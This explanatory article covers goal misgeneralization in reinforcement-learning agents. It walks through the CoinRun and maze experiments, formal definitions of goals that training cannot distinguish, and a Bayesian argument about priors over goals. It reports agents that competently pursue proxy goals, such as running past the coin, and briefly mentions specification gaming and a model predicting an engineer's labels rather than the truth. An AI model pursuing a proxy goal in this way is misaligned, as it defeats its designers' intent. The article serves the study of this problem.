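# Intended and Proxy Goals That Training Behavior Cannot Tell Apart

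## The coin and cheese experiments

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine-learning system learns a task well but, in a situation unlike its training, uses its skill to do something its designers did not intend. It can happen when two goals call for the same behavior throughout training. One is the intended goal, which the designers reward and want the system to pursue everywhere. The other is a proxy goal, which calls for different behavior outside training. Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind named the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). Langosco, Koch and colleagues adopted the name in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which presented the first demonstrations in agents that learn from reward. A video-game agent ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin, and a maze agent ran to a corner instead of to the cheese.

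Both agents are small and now old, but they are still the best place to start because anyone can see exactly what the designers rewarded, what the agents encountered in training, and what changed afterwards.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error, without being told which actions are right. At each step it receives an observation (in a video game, the picture on the screen), takes an action such as jumping or moving left, and receives a number called the reward. The designers write a reward function, a rule that sets the reward based on what just happened, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions leading to high reward become more likely.

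The agent's policy is its rule for acting, which gives the probability of each available action for a given observation. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. One of the maze agents below has about 3.5 million parameters.

Games of the kind used here come in levels. A level is one generated instance of a game or maze, with its own layout and object positions, and a generator program can turn out as many as the designers like. In the notation of Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ under a reward function $R$ is

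$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the game at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor a little below 1 that makes late rewards count for less. Langosco and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999, so a coin worth 10 that the agent reaches after 100 steps adds about 9 to the return. Training pushes up the average of this quantity over the training distribution, which is the range of levels the agent meets in training together with their frequencies.

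A situation is out of distribution if it never or almost never appears in the training distribution. A new level from the same generator doesn't qualify, because only its layout is new and the agent has trained on many levels like it. Agents that train on enough levels handle new ones well. *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of the internals of a game-playing network, reports that agents trained on 100 levels of a game finished almost all of those levels but only 62 to 64 percent of new ones. Agents trained on 100,000 levels finished more than 99 percent of both. Training on varied levels is the standard way to keep an agent from merely memorizing.

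### The coin

That study used CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. The only reward comes from collecting the coin.

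*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) later included CoinRun in Procgen, a new suite of games with generated levels. Procgen's CoinRun generator varies the number and type of platform sections, the positions of crates, the positions and types of obstacles, and the graphics, but keeps the coin at the far right.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on this game, by default for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, which took roughly 30 hours on one graphics processor. Touching the coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode (one play-through of a level). Nothing else earned a reward. In every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the trained agents reached it reliably. The experimenters then made test levels with the coin at a random spot that the agent could reach.

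In the test levels the agent still cleared obstacles as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It sometimes picked up the coin by accident on the way, and Langosco's group estimated how often this happened by making the coin invisible. The pattern held across several training runs with different random starting points.

Shah and colleagues got the same result with a different training algorithm and a network that, unlike Langosco's, had a memory of earlier frames. They trained agents with ten random seeds and tested each on 1,000 episodes. With the coin in the middle of the level, the agent again ran to the end and typically left the coin behind. In example videos that accompany *Goal Misgeneralization*, the character dodges monsters, reaches the end of the level without the coin, and stays in play until the episode times out with a reward of zero.

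### The cheese

In the standard version of Procgen's maze game, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese that can be anywhere in the maze. Langosco and colleagues, following an idea from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, changed the game so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. The walls still changed from level to level, so the agent had to learn to navigate mazes and could not memorize a route. When they put the cheese back at random spots for the test, the agent still went to the upper right corner.

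In the maze experiment, the experimenters deliberately narrowed the training levels, then tested the agent on something like the ordinary game. In CoinRun, the ordinary game was already narrow. Its designers were trying to produce agents that generalize, but they put the coin at the end of every level, presumably because platform games put the prize there. CoinRun is therefore stronger evidence that a gap between intended and proxy goals can get into a training set unintentionally. Neither experiment shows how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own collection of examples, many of which they designed to show the failure.

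"The agent goes to the corner" also oversimplifies what some of these networks do. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network from Langosco's group that had trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five patch at the upper right. They ran it on about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in about 71 percent of them. In others it went to the corner instead, and in a few it reached neither.

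The network's choices were not random, since a simple statistical model using only three distances (corner to cheese, and fork to cheese both in steps and in a straight line) correctly predicted in 82.4 percent of cases whether it would reach the cheese. The network was more likely to reach cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the maze determines which one wins. The 71 percent figure comes from a network trained with cheese placed across a wider area, so it does not overturn the result for agents whose cheese was always in the corner during training. But it is a reason not to assume that each agent has exactly one goal that can be identified from a few striking videos.

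### A failure of goal, with the skill intact

Agents often fail out of distribution, usually because they lose competence, which researchers call a capability failure. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues give the example of a CoinRun agent whose view of the game they corrupted by changing the contrast of the picture. The agent that runs past the coin is still competent, since it can see the obstacles, time its jumps and cross the level.

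One agent that Shah and colleagues studied shows both failures. It moves through a simulated three-dimensional world and earns reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order, which it has to discover. In training, a scripted bot that visited the spheres in that order often accompanied the agent, and the agent learned to follow it. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they left its view unchanged but used a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot accurately and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe its own past rewards. An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The distinction between the two failures matters in practice because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do worse than an incapable one.

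Langosco and colleagues turned the distinction into a formal definition, using a method that Laurent Orseau and others had devised for telling goal-directed agents from mere mechanisms. Take the path $\tau$ that the agent traced through the test level, and work out how probable that path is on two hypotheses:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R),\qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d).$$

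The left-hand sum runs over possible reward functions $R$ and gives the probability of the path if the policy is pursuing one of them. The right-hand sum runs over "devices" $d$, which are fixed rules that map an observation to an action without pursuing a goal. The weights $\eta$ give the prior plausibility of each reward function or device. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent's reward in the test levels is low but, on average over its paths, $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)>p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$.

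The researchers tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, where a device reacts only to the kind of square in front of it. For paths that led straight to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the policy was goal-directed. For paths that wandered at random until they happened on a memorized route, it gave 0.067. Both results are correct, but the researchers had scripted the paths to imitate the two failures, so the experiment tests the definition and provides no evidence about trained networks. They also say that the calculations quickly become intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun and the maze, the judgment that the agent is competent and goal-directed rests on watching it play. That seems good enough here, because few mechanical accidents would repeatedly carry a character safely across a whole level of hazards to the same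 place.

### Why the reward was not at fault

Designers sometimes reward the wrong thing, a problem usually called reward misspecification or specification gaming. If the CoinRun designers had rewarded the agent for every step it moved to the right, an agent that ran past the coin would have earned full reward, and the reward function would have been to blame.

The reward function gave reward only for collecting the coin. Langosco and colleagues point out a simple way to test whether a reward function is at fault, which is to use it to score the unwanted behavior. If the reward function is at fault, the behavior scores well. An agent that reaches the end of the level without collecting the coin scores zero, so the reward function is not at fault here.

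Shah and colleagues distinguish specification gaming, which comes from a gap between what the designers intend and the objective they write down, from goal misgeneralization, which comes from a gap between that objective and what the trained system does. In their account of goal misgeneralization, the training feedback is correct but underspecified, meaning that more than one goal fits all of it.

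The designers also chose the levels, so they did make a mistake, but a better reward function could not have fixed it. A large penalty for running past the coin, for example, would not have changed training, because the coin always lay against the far wall, where no agent could run past it.

### What it means for an agent to "pursue" a goal

Shah and colleagues call a model's behavior in some setting consistent with a goal if one can view that behavior, with no further tuning, as performing the corresponding task well. Under this definition, an agent described as pursuing the corner need not represent the corner as a goal internally or want to reach it. Several goals can be consistent with the same behavior in the same setting.

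Their definition of capability, which they call provisional, is similar. A model is capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to perform the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal, but its behavior is not consistent with that goal and is consistent with some other goal. The capability requirement goes beyond the definition of Langosco and colleagues. It excludes cases where the agent fails to do what the designers wanted simply because it could not have done it.

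In CoinRun's training levels, the agent's behavior is consistent with reaching the coin and also with reaching the right-hand end. In the test levels it is consistent only with reaching the right-hand end, or something close to that. (Heading for the wall would fit the test levels as well, and Langosco's group needed a further experiment, with a wall the agent could pass through, to set that reading aside.)

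The definition is useful because an observer can apply it by watching the agent. But since it defines a goal by behavior in a particular setting, it implies that the agent had both goals during training. That does not help predict what the agent will do when the coin is somewhere else.

### Before the coin moved

The effect demonstrated in the 2022 experiments has since appeared in new games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote three small grid-worlds. In the first, a mouse hunts for cheese that is usually in the top left corner during training. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. The third, which follows another of Langosco's experiments, rewards the mouse for opening chests with keys and trains it where chests are plentiful and keys are scarce. When too few training levels distinguished the proxy from the intended goal, standard training produced agents that scored well on the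 proxy and badly on the intended goal in levels where the two differed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used Langosco's learning algorithm and much the same network, so their work adds new games, whereas the CoinRun replication by Shah and colleagues kept the game and changed the learner.

All of these results came from moving something and watching what the agent did. It is less clear whether anyone could have predicted them. *Understanding RL Vision* had closely examined a CoinRun agent before Langosco's group published its experiments. That agent had trained for around 2 billion steps and failed only about one level in 200. The paper found features in the agent's network that picked out coins, enemies and buzzsaws. Coins also appeared to raise the agent's value function, the network's running estimate of the reward still to come. Once, the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the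 background for a coin, and the estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single step.

That analysis gave reasonable grounds to conclude that the agent was after the coin, but in every level it had played, seeing the coin also meant that the end of the level was near. It is therefore unclear whether anyone could have predicted where the agent would go before the coin was moved. Such predictions are still difficult. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) starts from the observation that the field still lacks a principled understanding of how such agents will generalize from their training history.

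## What it means for two goals to be indistinguishable

The coin and the end of the level went together in CoinRun's training levels, as did the cheese and the corner in the altered maze. "Went together" can mean several things, some much stronger than others. Two goals may have exactly the same best ways of acting. Pursuing one may serve the other, but not the reverse. Or the goals may conflict so rarely that an agent loses almost nothing by ignoring the conflict. Three groups of researchers have given exact definitions, and the differences are easiest to see in a game small enough to work out by hand.

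### Five cells and a coin

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. At each step it moves one cell left or right, or stays where it is. The intended goal gives a reward of 1 when the agent first enters the cell that holds the coin. The proxy goal gives a reward of 1 when the agent first enters cell 5. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward counts as 1 on the first move, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third.

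In training, the agent starts in cell 1 and the coin lies in cell 5, so entering cell 5 and reaching the coin are the same event. Every policy therefore gets the same return under both goals, even one that lingers in cell 2 or never reaches cell 5. The best policy is to move right four times, and its return is $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

### The same optimal policies

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study how to train an AI system to report honestly what it knows. Part of the difficulty is that training can reward two different goals equally, and they give that situation a definition. A training environment comes with a set $\mathcal{S}$ of distributions, each of which fixes how likely the various situations are. The environment is ambiguous between the training objective $U$ and another goal $\tilde U$ if the two have the same optimal policies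 on every distribution $\sigma$ in $\mathcal{S}$:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U]=\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U]\quad\text{for all }\sigma\in\mathcal{S}.$$

They call this goal-environment ambiguity. The corridor with the coin in cell 5 satisfies it.

Ambiguity does no harm if the two goals also agree everywhere else, so Friedl and colleagues add a second definition. A goal $\tilde U$ substantially diverges from $U$ if there is some distribution on which every policy that maximizes $\tilde U$ scores far worse on $U$ than the best available policy. They do not put a number on "far worse."

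In one example, an agent learns to predict whether pieces of code are correct from labels that a human engineer supplies. If every label in training is right, an agent that predicts the truth and an agent that predicts what the engineer would write are both optimal. They make different predictions on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Equality of the two sets is a strict condition. If the agent can see which level it is in, as it can in the corridor, it can act optimally in each level separately, so a policy is optimal on a mixture of levels only if it is optimal in every level the mixture produces. The goals are therefore not ambiguous if their optimal policies differ in a single level, even if that level appears only once in a million episodes.

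### A relation that runs one way

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask for less. They classify single levels rather than whole distributions, and they call a level $\theta$ non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal $\tilde R$ is also optimal for the intended goal $R$:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level can be non-distinguishing even if some policy that is optimal for the intended goal does very poorly on the proxy goal.

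Moving the coin to cell 3 shows the difference. The agent still starts in cell 1, and the episode continues after it picks up the coin. An agent heading for cell 5 must pass through cell 3, so it collects the coin on its second move, the earliest possible, and earns the maximum of 0.9. Every policy that is optimal for the proxy is therefore optimal for the intended goal. But an agent that takes the coin and stays in cell 3 is also optimal for the intended goal, and it earns nothing under the proxy. The two sets of optimal policies now differ, so the goals are not ambiguous in the sense of Friedl and colleagues, but the level is still non-distinguishing.

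The one-way relation suits the question of what training can correct, because training scores the agent only by the intended goal. In a non-distinguishing level, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly already has the highest possible score, so nothing in that level pushes it to change. It doesn't matter whether an agent that pursues the intended goal would also do well by the proxy. The proof of Friedl and colleagues' impossibility lemma likewise uses only the fact that a policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the training objective.

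The goals conflict only if the best route under the proxy goal misses the coin or reaches it late, so moving the coin is not always enough. If the agent starts in cell 3 and the coin lies in cell 2, an agent pursuing the intended goal steps left and earns 1 on its first move. An agent pursuing the proxy goal goes right and reaches cell 5 on its second move without collecting the coin. By the intended goal, it earns 0 if it stops there, or $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$ if it turns round and reaches the coin on its fifth move.

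Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level with a conflict like this one $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best return under the intended goal. The agent that stops in cell 5 falls short by 1, so the level is $C$-distinguishing for every $C$ below 1. Substantial divergence is harder to meet because every policy that is optimal for the proxy must do badly, including the one that turns back and earns 0.656. Whether 0.656 is far enough below 1 is a matter of judgment.

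Because the definition requires only "at least one policy", a level can count as distinguishing even if a particular agent that pursues the proxy loses nothing there. In CoinRun, touching the coin ends the episode, and in the cheese maze of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, collecting the cheese does. If the same rule applies to the corridor with the start in cell 1 and the coin in cell 3, the agent can never reach cell 5, because it would have to pass the coin first. Every policy then earns 0 under the proxy, so every policy is optimal for the proxy, including standing still, which also earns 0 under the intended goal. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, although an agent that always walks right would collect the coin and receive the full 0.9. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "possibly" distinguishing for this reason.

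| Start | Coin | After the agent takes the coin | Best return under the intended goal | Return of an agent that walks right and stops in cell 5 | Same optimal policies for both goals? | Non-distinguishing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | either rule | 0.729 | 0.729 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 3 | episode runs on | 0.9 | 0.9 | no | yes |
| 1 | 3 | episode ends | 0.9 | 0.9 | no | no |
| 3 | 2 | either rule | 1 | 0 | no | no |

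The same complications occur in real test levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a maze with the cheese away from the corner distinguishes the goals "in most cases." One exception arises because their level generator does not guarantee an open path from the mouse to the cheese. If walls block every path, no policy can get any reward under the intended goal, so all policies are equally good by that goal and the level cannot distinguish it from the proxy.

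### Differences that no environment can reveal

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent that behaves optimally and tries to infer its reward function. The reward function is unidentifiable when several reward functions fit the observations equally well. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a harmless kind of unidentifiability from a kind that matters.

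Two reward functions are behaviorally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, however the agent's actions connect those states. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding the same constant to the reward of every state, gives an equivalent one. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which result from subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3. Conversely, they prove that if two reward functions still differ after both are put on a scale from 0 to 1, they have different optimal policies in some environment.

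Rescaling and shifting are sources of what they call representational unidentifiability. No experiment can remove it, and none needs to, because an optimal agent acts the same whether its reward is counted in dollars or cents. But shifting can change the optimal behavior in games that end. Suppose reaching the coin in the corridor ends the episode, and a designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step the agent stays in play. Walking straight to the coin now earns about 4.17 in total, while staying away from it forever earns 10. The shift is harmless only if the agent keeps receiving the bonus after the game ends.

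A constant reward function is a third source. If every state is worth the same, every policy is optimal, so the constant function fits any behavior at all. The algebra shows why. By a theorem of Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, a policy $\pi$ is optimal for a list of state rewards $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0.$$

Here $P_a$ gives the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, and $P_\pi$ gives them under the policy. The term $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the value of each state, meaning the discounted reward the policy collects from there on. The inequality requires that the policy's own action lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would. If all states have the same value, the left-hand side is zero, so every policy satisfies the inequality.

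Experimental unidentifiability, the kind that matters, arises when the observed behavior is optimal under two reward functions that are not equivalent, so that some other environment would separate them. Amin and Singh illustrate it with a walled grid in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. Either only $x$ is rewarding, or another square $y$ is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through $y$ whenever a shortest path to $x$ allows it. Both explanations fit every move. When the walls are moved, the agent's routes show that $y$ is rewarding, and that the agent prefers $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4 steps away. Much of their paper is about how to choose such environments efficiently.

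The corridor's two goals fit this second description. To write them in Amin and Singh's terms, let a state record both the agent's cell and the coin's cell, which makes 25 states. The intended goal puts a 1 on the five states in which the two cells match. The proxy puts a 1 on the five states in which the agent is in cell 5. The two lists share a single 1, and both already run from 0 to 1, so the goals are not equivalent. But with the coin always in cell 5, the agent only ever visits five of the 25 states, and on those five both lists read 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. (Amin and Singh pay the reward again for every step the agent stays in a rewarding state. That makes no difference with the coin in cell 5. With the coin in cell 3 it would, because an agent pursuing the intended goal would then stay on the coin.)

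Amin and Singh's condition concerns the behavior an observer actually saw, whereas the other two definitions compare all the optimal policies of one goal with all the optimal policies of another. Consider the corridor with the coin in cell 3, one-off rewards and an episode that continues after the agent takes the coin. If the agent takes the coin and walks on to cell 5, its behavior is optimal for both goals, so the observer cannot tell which one it was pursuing. If it takes the coin and stops, the observer can conclude that it was not pursuing cell 5 optimally. Training on this level exerts no pressure against the proxy, but an observer can still learn something from the level, depending on what the agent does.

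Langosco and colleagues connect goal misgeneralization to inverse reinforcement learning, and write that it can arise when an agent meets the situations that separate its goal from the intended one only at test time. The two problems are analogous but not identical. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent that already has a reward function and behaves optimally for it, whereas in training the reward function is known and it is uncertain what kind of agent it will produce.

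### Goals that almost coincide

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the two goals do not coincide exactly in training. Suppose that 999 training episodes in 1,000 use the ordinary corridor level and one uses the level with the start in cell 3 and the coin in cell 2. The goals are then no longer ambiguous under the definition of Friedl and colleagues. But an agent that always walks right and stops in cell 5 has an average return of about 0.7283, and the best possible average is about 0.7293. Ignoring the episodes that distinguish the goals therefore lowers the agent's average return by less than 0.2 percent.

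Langosco and colleagues built a game, Keys and Chests, in which the proxy doesn't perfectly match the intended goal even in training. The idea was Matthew Barnett's, and they implemented it by adapting another Procgen game. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests, and it picks up any key it comes across. When it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the agent loses one key. Only opening a chest earns reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

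At test time the agent routinely went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

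An agent that cared only for keys and never touched a chest would have earned nothing in training, so training did separate pure key-collecting from the intended goal. It put much less pressure on an agent that opened chests but gave keys too high a priority. With 3 keys and 10 chests, as in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version, an agent can open at most three chests and needs every key to do it. Fetching all the keys first only delays opening the chests. At the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a delay of 20 steps reduces the value of a chest by about 2 percent. With 10 keys and 3 chests, seven of the keys are useless, and an agent with the same priorities wastes much of the episode collecting them.

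Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore describe the levels with scarce keys as only "approximately" non-distinguishing. Under their definitions, a level is neither non-distinguishing nor $C$-distinguishing if pursuing the proxy reduces reward under the intended goal, but never by more than $C$.

Monster Gridworld, a game by Shah and colleagues, shows more clearly how training can contain the relevant information without using it. The agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gets a reward of 1 for each apple and −1 when a monster catches it without a shield. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The monsters chase the agent, and each has a 20 percent chance of moving twice in a turn, so running away does not work for long. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples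 once they are gone.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on episodes of 200 steps. They trained ten agents for each length, for at least 3 billion steps each, and dropped the best and the worst performer before averaging. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step episodes rarely experienced a world without them. In the longer test episodes, these agents kept collecting shields after the monsters had been destroyed and shields were no longer useful. They collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at about the rate of an agent that moves at random.

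In CoinRun's standard levels, no training record could have shown whether the reward came from the coin or from reaching the end of the level. In Monster Gridworld, the record did show what earned the reward. Agents trained on short episodes ate some apples, receiving 1 for each, and never received anything for picking up a shield, so a person reading the log could have worked out that shields were only a means. The training algorithm only adjusts the policy toward whatever brings in more reward, and a policy that always preferred shields did well enough on 25-step episodes.

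Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals, from preferring shields only when monsters are present to always preferring them, all of which fit the short episodes reasonably well. Agents trained on those episodes ended up somewhere in the middle, going for shields more than they should have but not at every opportunity.

### Agents that make mistakes

The three exact definitions all compare optimal policies, but trained agents are not quite optimal. Two goals can have the same optimal policies and still penalize the same mistake by different amounts, so imperfect agents pursuing them may behave differently even in training.

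Another goal for the corridor, "make progress," gives a reward of 0.25 whenever the agent enters a cell further right than any it has visited so far. With the start in cell 1 and the coin in cell 5, the only best plan is still to move right four times, so the progress and coin goals have the same optimal policies. But an agent that stops in cell 4 gets about 0.68 of a possible 0.86 under the progress goal and nothing under the coin goal. A slightly careless agent would therefore probably stop short more often if it were pursuing progress.

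How much an observer can learn from this depends on how agents make mistakes. Langosco and colleagues mention the popular maximum-entropy model, in which the probability of a path is proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, where $R(\tau)$ is the path's reward. Under that model, with discounted rewards, an agent pursuing the coin stops in cell 4 about 0.48 times as often as it walks straight to cell 5, compared with 0.83 times for an agent pursuing progress. An observer with enough recorded walks could tell the two apart without changing the level.

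In their grid calculations, Langosco and colleagues modeled an agent that acts at random on some fraction of its steps and otherwise takes the best action. They averaged over all possible fractions. In this model, a mistake is equally likely however bad it is. Two goals with the same best action in every state therefore produce the same distribution of paths, and no number of recorded paths can distinguish them.

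Under the maximum-entropy model, rescaling the reward also changes the agent's behavior. If the coin is worth 10, as in CoinRun, instead of 1, an agent pursuing it stops in cell 4 only about 0.0007 times as often as it goes on to cell 5. Amin and Singh's theorem still holds because it concerns optimal agents, but an observer who wants to learn from an agent's errors cannot treat the scale of the reward as arbitrary.

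None of this helps distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the corridor. In the training level, the two goals give the same return to every path, good or bad, so any model that derives mistakes from the reward predicts the same mistakes for both. Agents pursuing them could still make different mistakes, because an agent has to recognize its target. The CoinRun network examined in *Understanding RL Vision* once mistook a shape in the background for a coin. An agent pursuing the coin might occasionally veer toward such a shape, while an agent pursuing the end of the level would have no reason to. Whether that happens depends on how the particular network recognizes objects, so comparing the two goals can't determine it.

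## Why training behavior cannot show which goal will generalize

When two goals call for the same behavior in every training level, watching the agent train gives an observer no way to choose between them. The argument for this is short enough to set out in steps:

1. The only evidence about the agent's goal is its behavior on the training distribution.
2. An agent pursuing the intended goal and an agent pursuing the proxy goal would be equally likely to produce that behavior.
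3. Outside the training distribution, those two agents would behave differently.
4. Nothing else makes either goal more likely than the other.
5. Therefore the evidence does not favor one prediction about the agent's behavior outside training over the other.

The argument is valid, so any dispute must be about the premises. Premises 1 to 3 imply that watching the agent in training does not change how likely one goal is relative to the other. Premise 4 adds that the two goals were equally likely beforehand. Someone with a good reason to expect the intended goal can reject premise 4, but must still accept that this reason did not come from watching the agent train.

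### Odds that training does not move

Bayes' rule puts numbers on this. Langosco and colleagues use it to work out how plausible each reward function $R$ is as the agent's goal once an observer has seen the agent trace a path $\tau$. They multiply the goal's prior plausibility, $\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$, by the likelihood, which is the probability that an agent with that goal would trace this path. Rescaling the products so that they add up to 1 over all the goals gives the posterior, the plausibility of each goal afterwards. Dividing the posterior of the intended goal $R$ by that of the proxy $\tilde R$ removes the rescaling:

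$$\frac{\eta_{\rm agt}(R\mid\tau)}{\eta_{\rm agt}(\tilde R\mid\tau)}=\frac{p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)}{p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid\tilde R)}\cdot\frac{\eta_{\rm agt}(R)}{\eta_{\rm agt}(\tilde R)}.$$

Suppose an observer starts out 30 percent confident that a CoinRun agent is pursuing the coin and 70 percent confident that it is pursuing the end of the level. (The numbers in this example are invented.) If every training episode is equally likely under both goals, each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds stay at 3 to 7 even after a million episodes.

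An observer can learn much more from a single episode with the coin moved. Suppose an agent pursuing the coin would still miss it in 5 percent of such levels through clumsiness, while an agent pursuing the end of the level would miss it in 80 percent. If the observer is 30 percent confident that the agent is pursuing the coin and then sees it run past the coin once, that confidence drops to under 3 percent.

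The odds stay the same only if the tie in premise 2 is exact. If each training episode were one part in 10,000 more probable under the coin goal, 100,000 independent episodes would multiply the odds in its favor by about 22,000, and the observer would end up more than 99.9 percent sure that the goal is the coin. So in principle an observer can use a long training record to tell apart goals that predict slightly different behavior. But the observer would have to know the likelihoods to that accuracy, and nobody can model a large network's mistakes anywhere near that precisely.

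### One walk down the corridor

To compute a likelihood, an observer needs a model of how an agent with a given goal acts. Langosco's group adapted the model in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), a paper about when it makes sense to describe a system by its goal. The paper starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing by its physics and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. Describing a falling stone as "wanting to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws do better. For AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, the goal is the better description, because "it wants to win at Go" is short, while a mechanical description of its policy network would be a very long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

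As in the grid calculations of Langosco's group, the agent errs on some unknown fraction of its steps, and the observer averages over all possible fractions. If there are $A$ possible actions and always exactly one best one, a path of $T$ steps that includes $T^+$ best actions has probability

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)=\frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{T^+}^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{A-1}\right)^{T-T^+}.$$

In the five-cell corridor with the coin in cell 5, the agent has three possible actions and moves right four times. All four moves are best if its goal is the coin, and also if its goal is cell 5, so the formula gives 1/5 for each goal. If its goal is to reach cell 3 and stay there, only the first two moves are best, and the formula gives 1/120.

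If the observer's priors for these three goals were 27, 63 and 10 percent, the probabilities after the walk are about 29.9, 69.7 and 0.5 percent. One walk has nearly eliminated cell 3, so training behavior can be useful evidence about goals. But the probabilities of the coin and the end of the corridor rose by the same factor, so the odds between them are still 3 to 7.

The observer can also ask whether the walker is an agent or a device that reacts only to the kind of cell ahead. If every set of response probabilities for such a device is equally plausible beforehand, the average chance of this walk is 1/30. Starting from even odds between agents and devices, as Orseau and colleagues do, the observer is now about 84 percent sure that the walker is an agent, but still cannot tell from this which goal the agent has.

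A remark in *Agents and Devices* seems to contradict all this. Orseau and colleagues point out that, for a mixture covering every device a computer could simulate, the observer's initial bias quickly vanishes as the path gets longer. The reason applies to any mixture. If the observer gives the correct hypothesis a weight of $w$, the mixture assigns every path at least $w$ times the probability that the correct hypothesis assigns to it. Starting with the wrong weight therefore adds at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits to the observer's total prediction loss, however long the observer watches. For a weight of 30 percent, that is only about 1.7 bits.

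The guarantee limits the observer's total loss but not when that loss occurs. While the coin stays at the end, both goals predict the same moves, so the observer's forecasts are equally good whichever goal the agent has, and the weights don't change. If the agent is pursuing the coin, the observer incurs the full 1.7 bits in the first levels where the goals predict different moves. That timing is fine for someone who only wants to forecast a long sequence, but more of a problem for someone who has already deployed the agent and learns its goal from what it does there.

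When two goals predict the training behavior equally well, more of that behavior does not reduce the influence of the prior, so it matters a great deal where the prior comes from. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define. Orseau and colleagues gave equal weight to four colored balloons that the system in their grid-world might be heading for. They also consider weighting each hypothesis by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of its description in some chosen programming language. "The coin" and "the right-hand end" would then get different weights in different languages, and no amount of training behavior would correct the choice of language.

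### What a training strategy may produce

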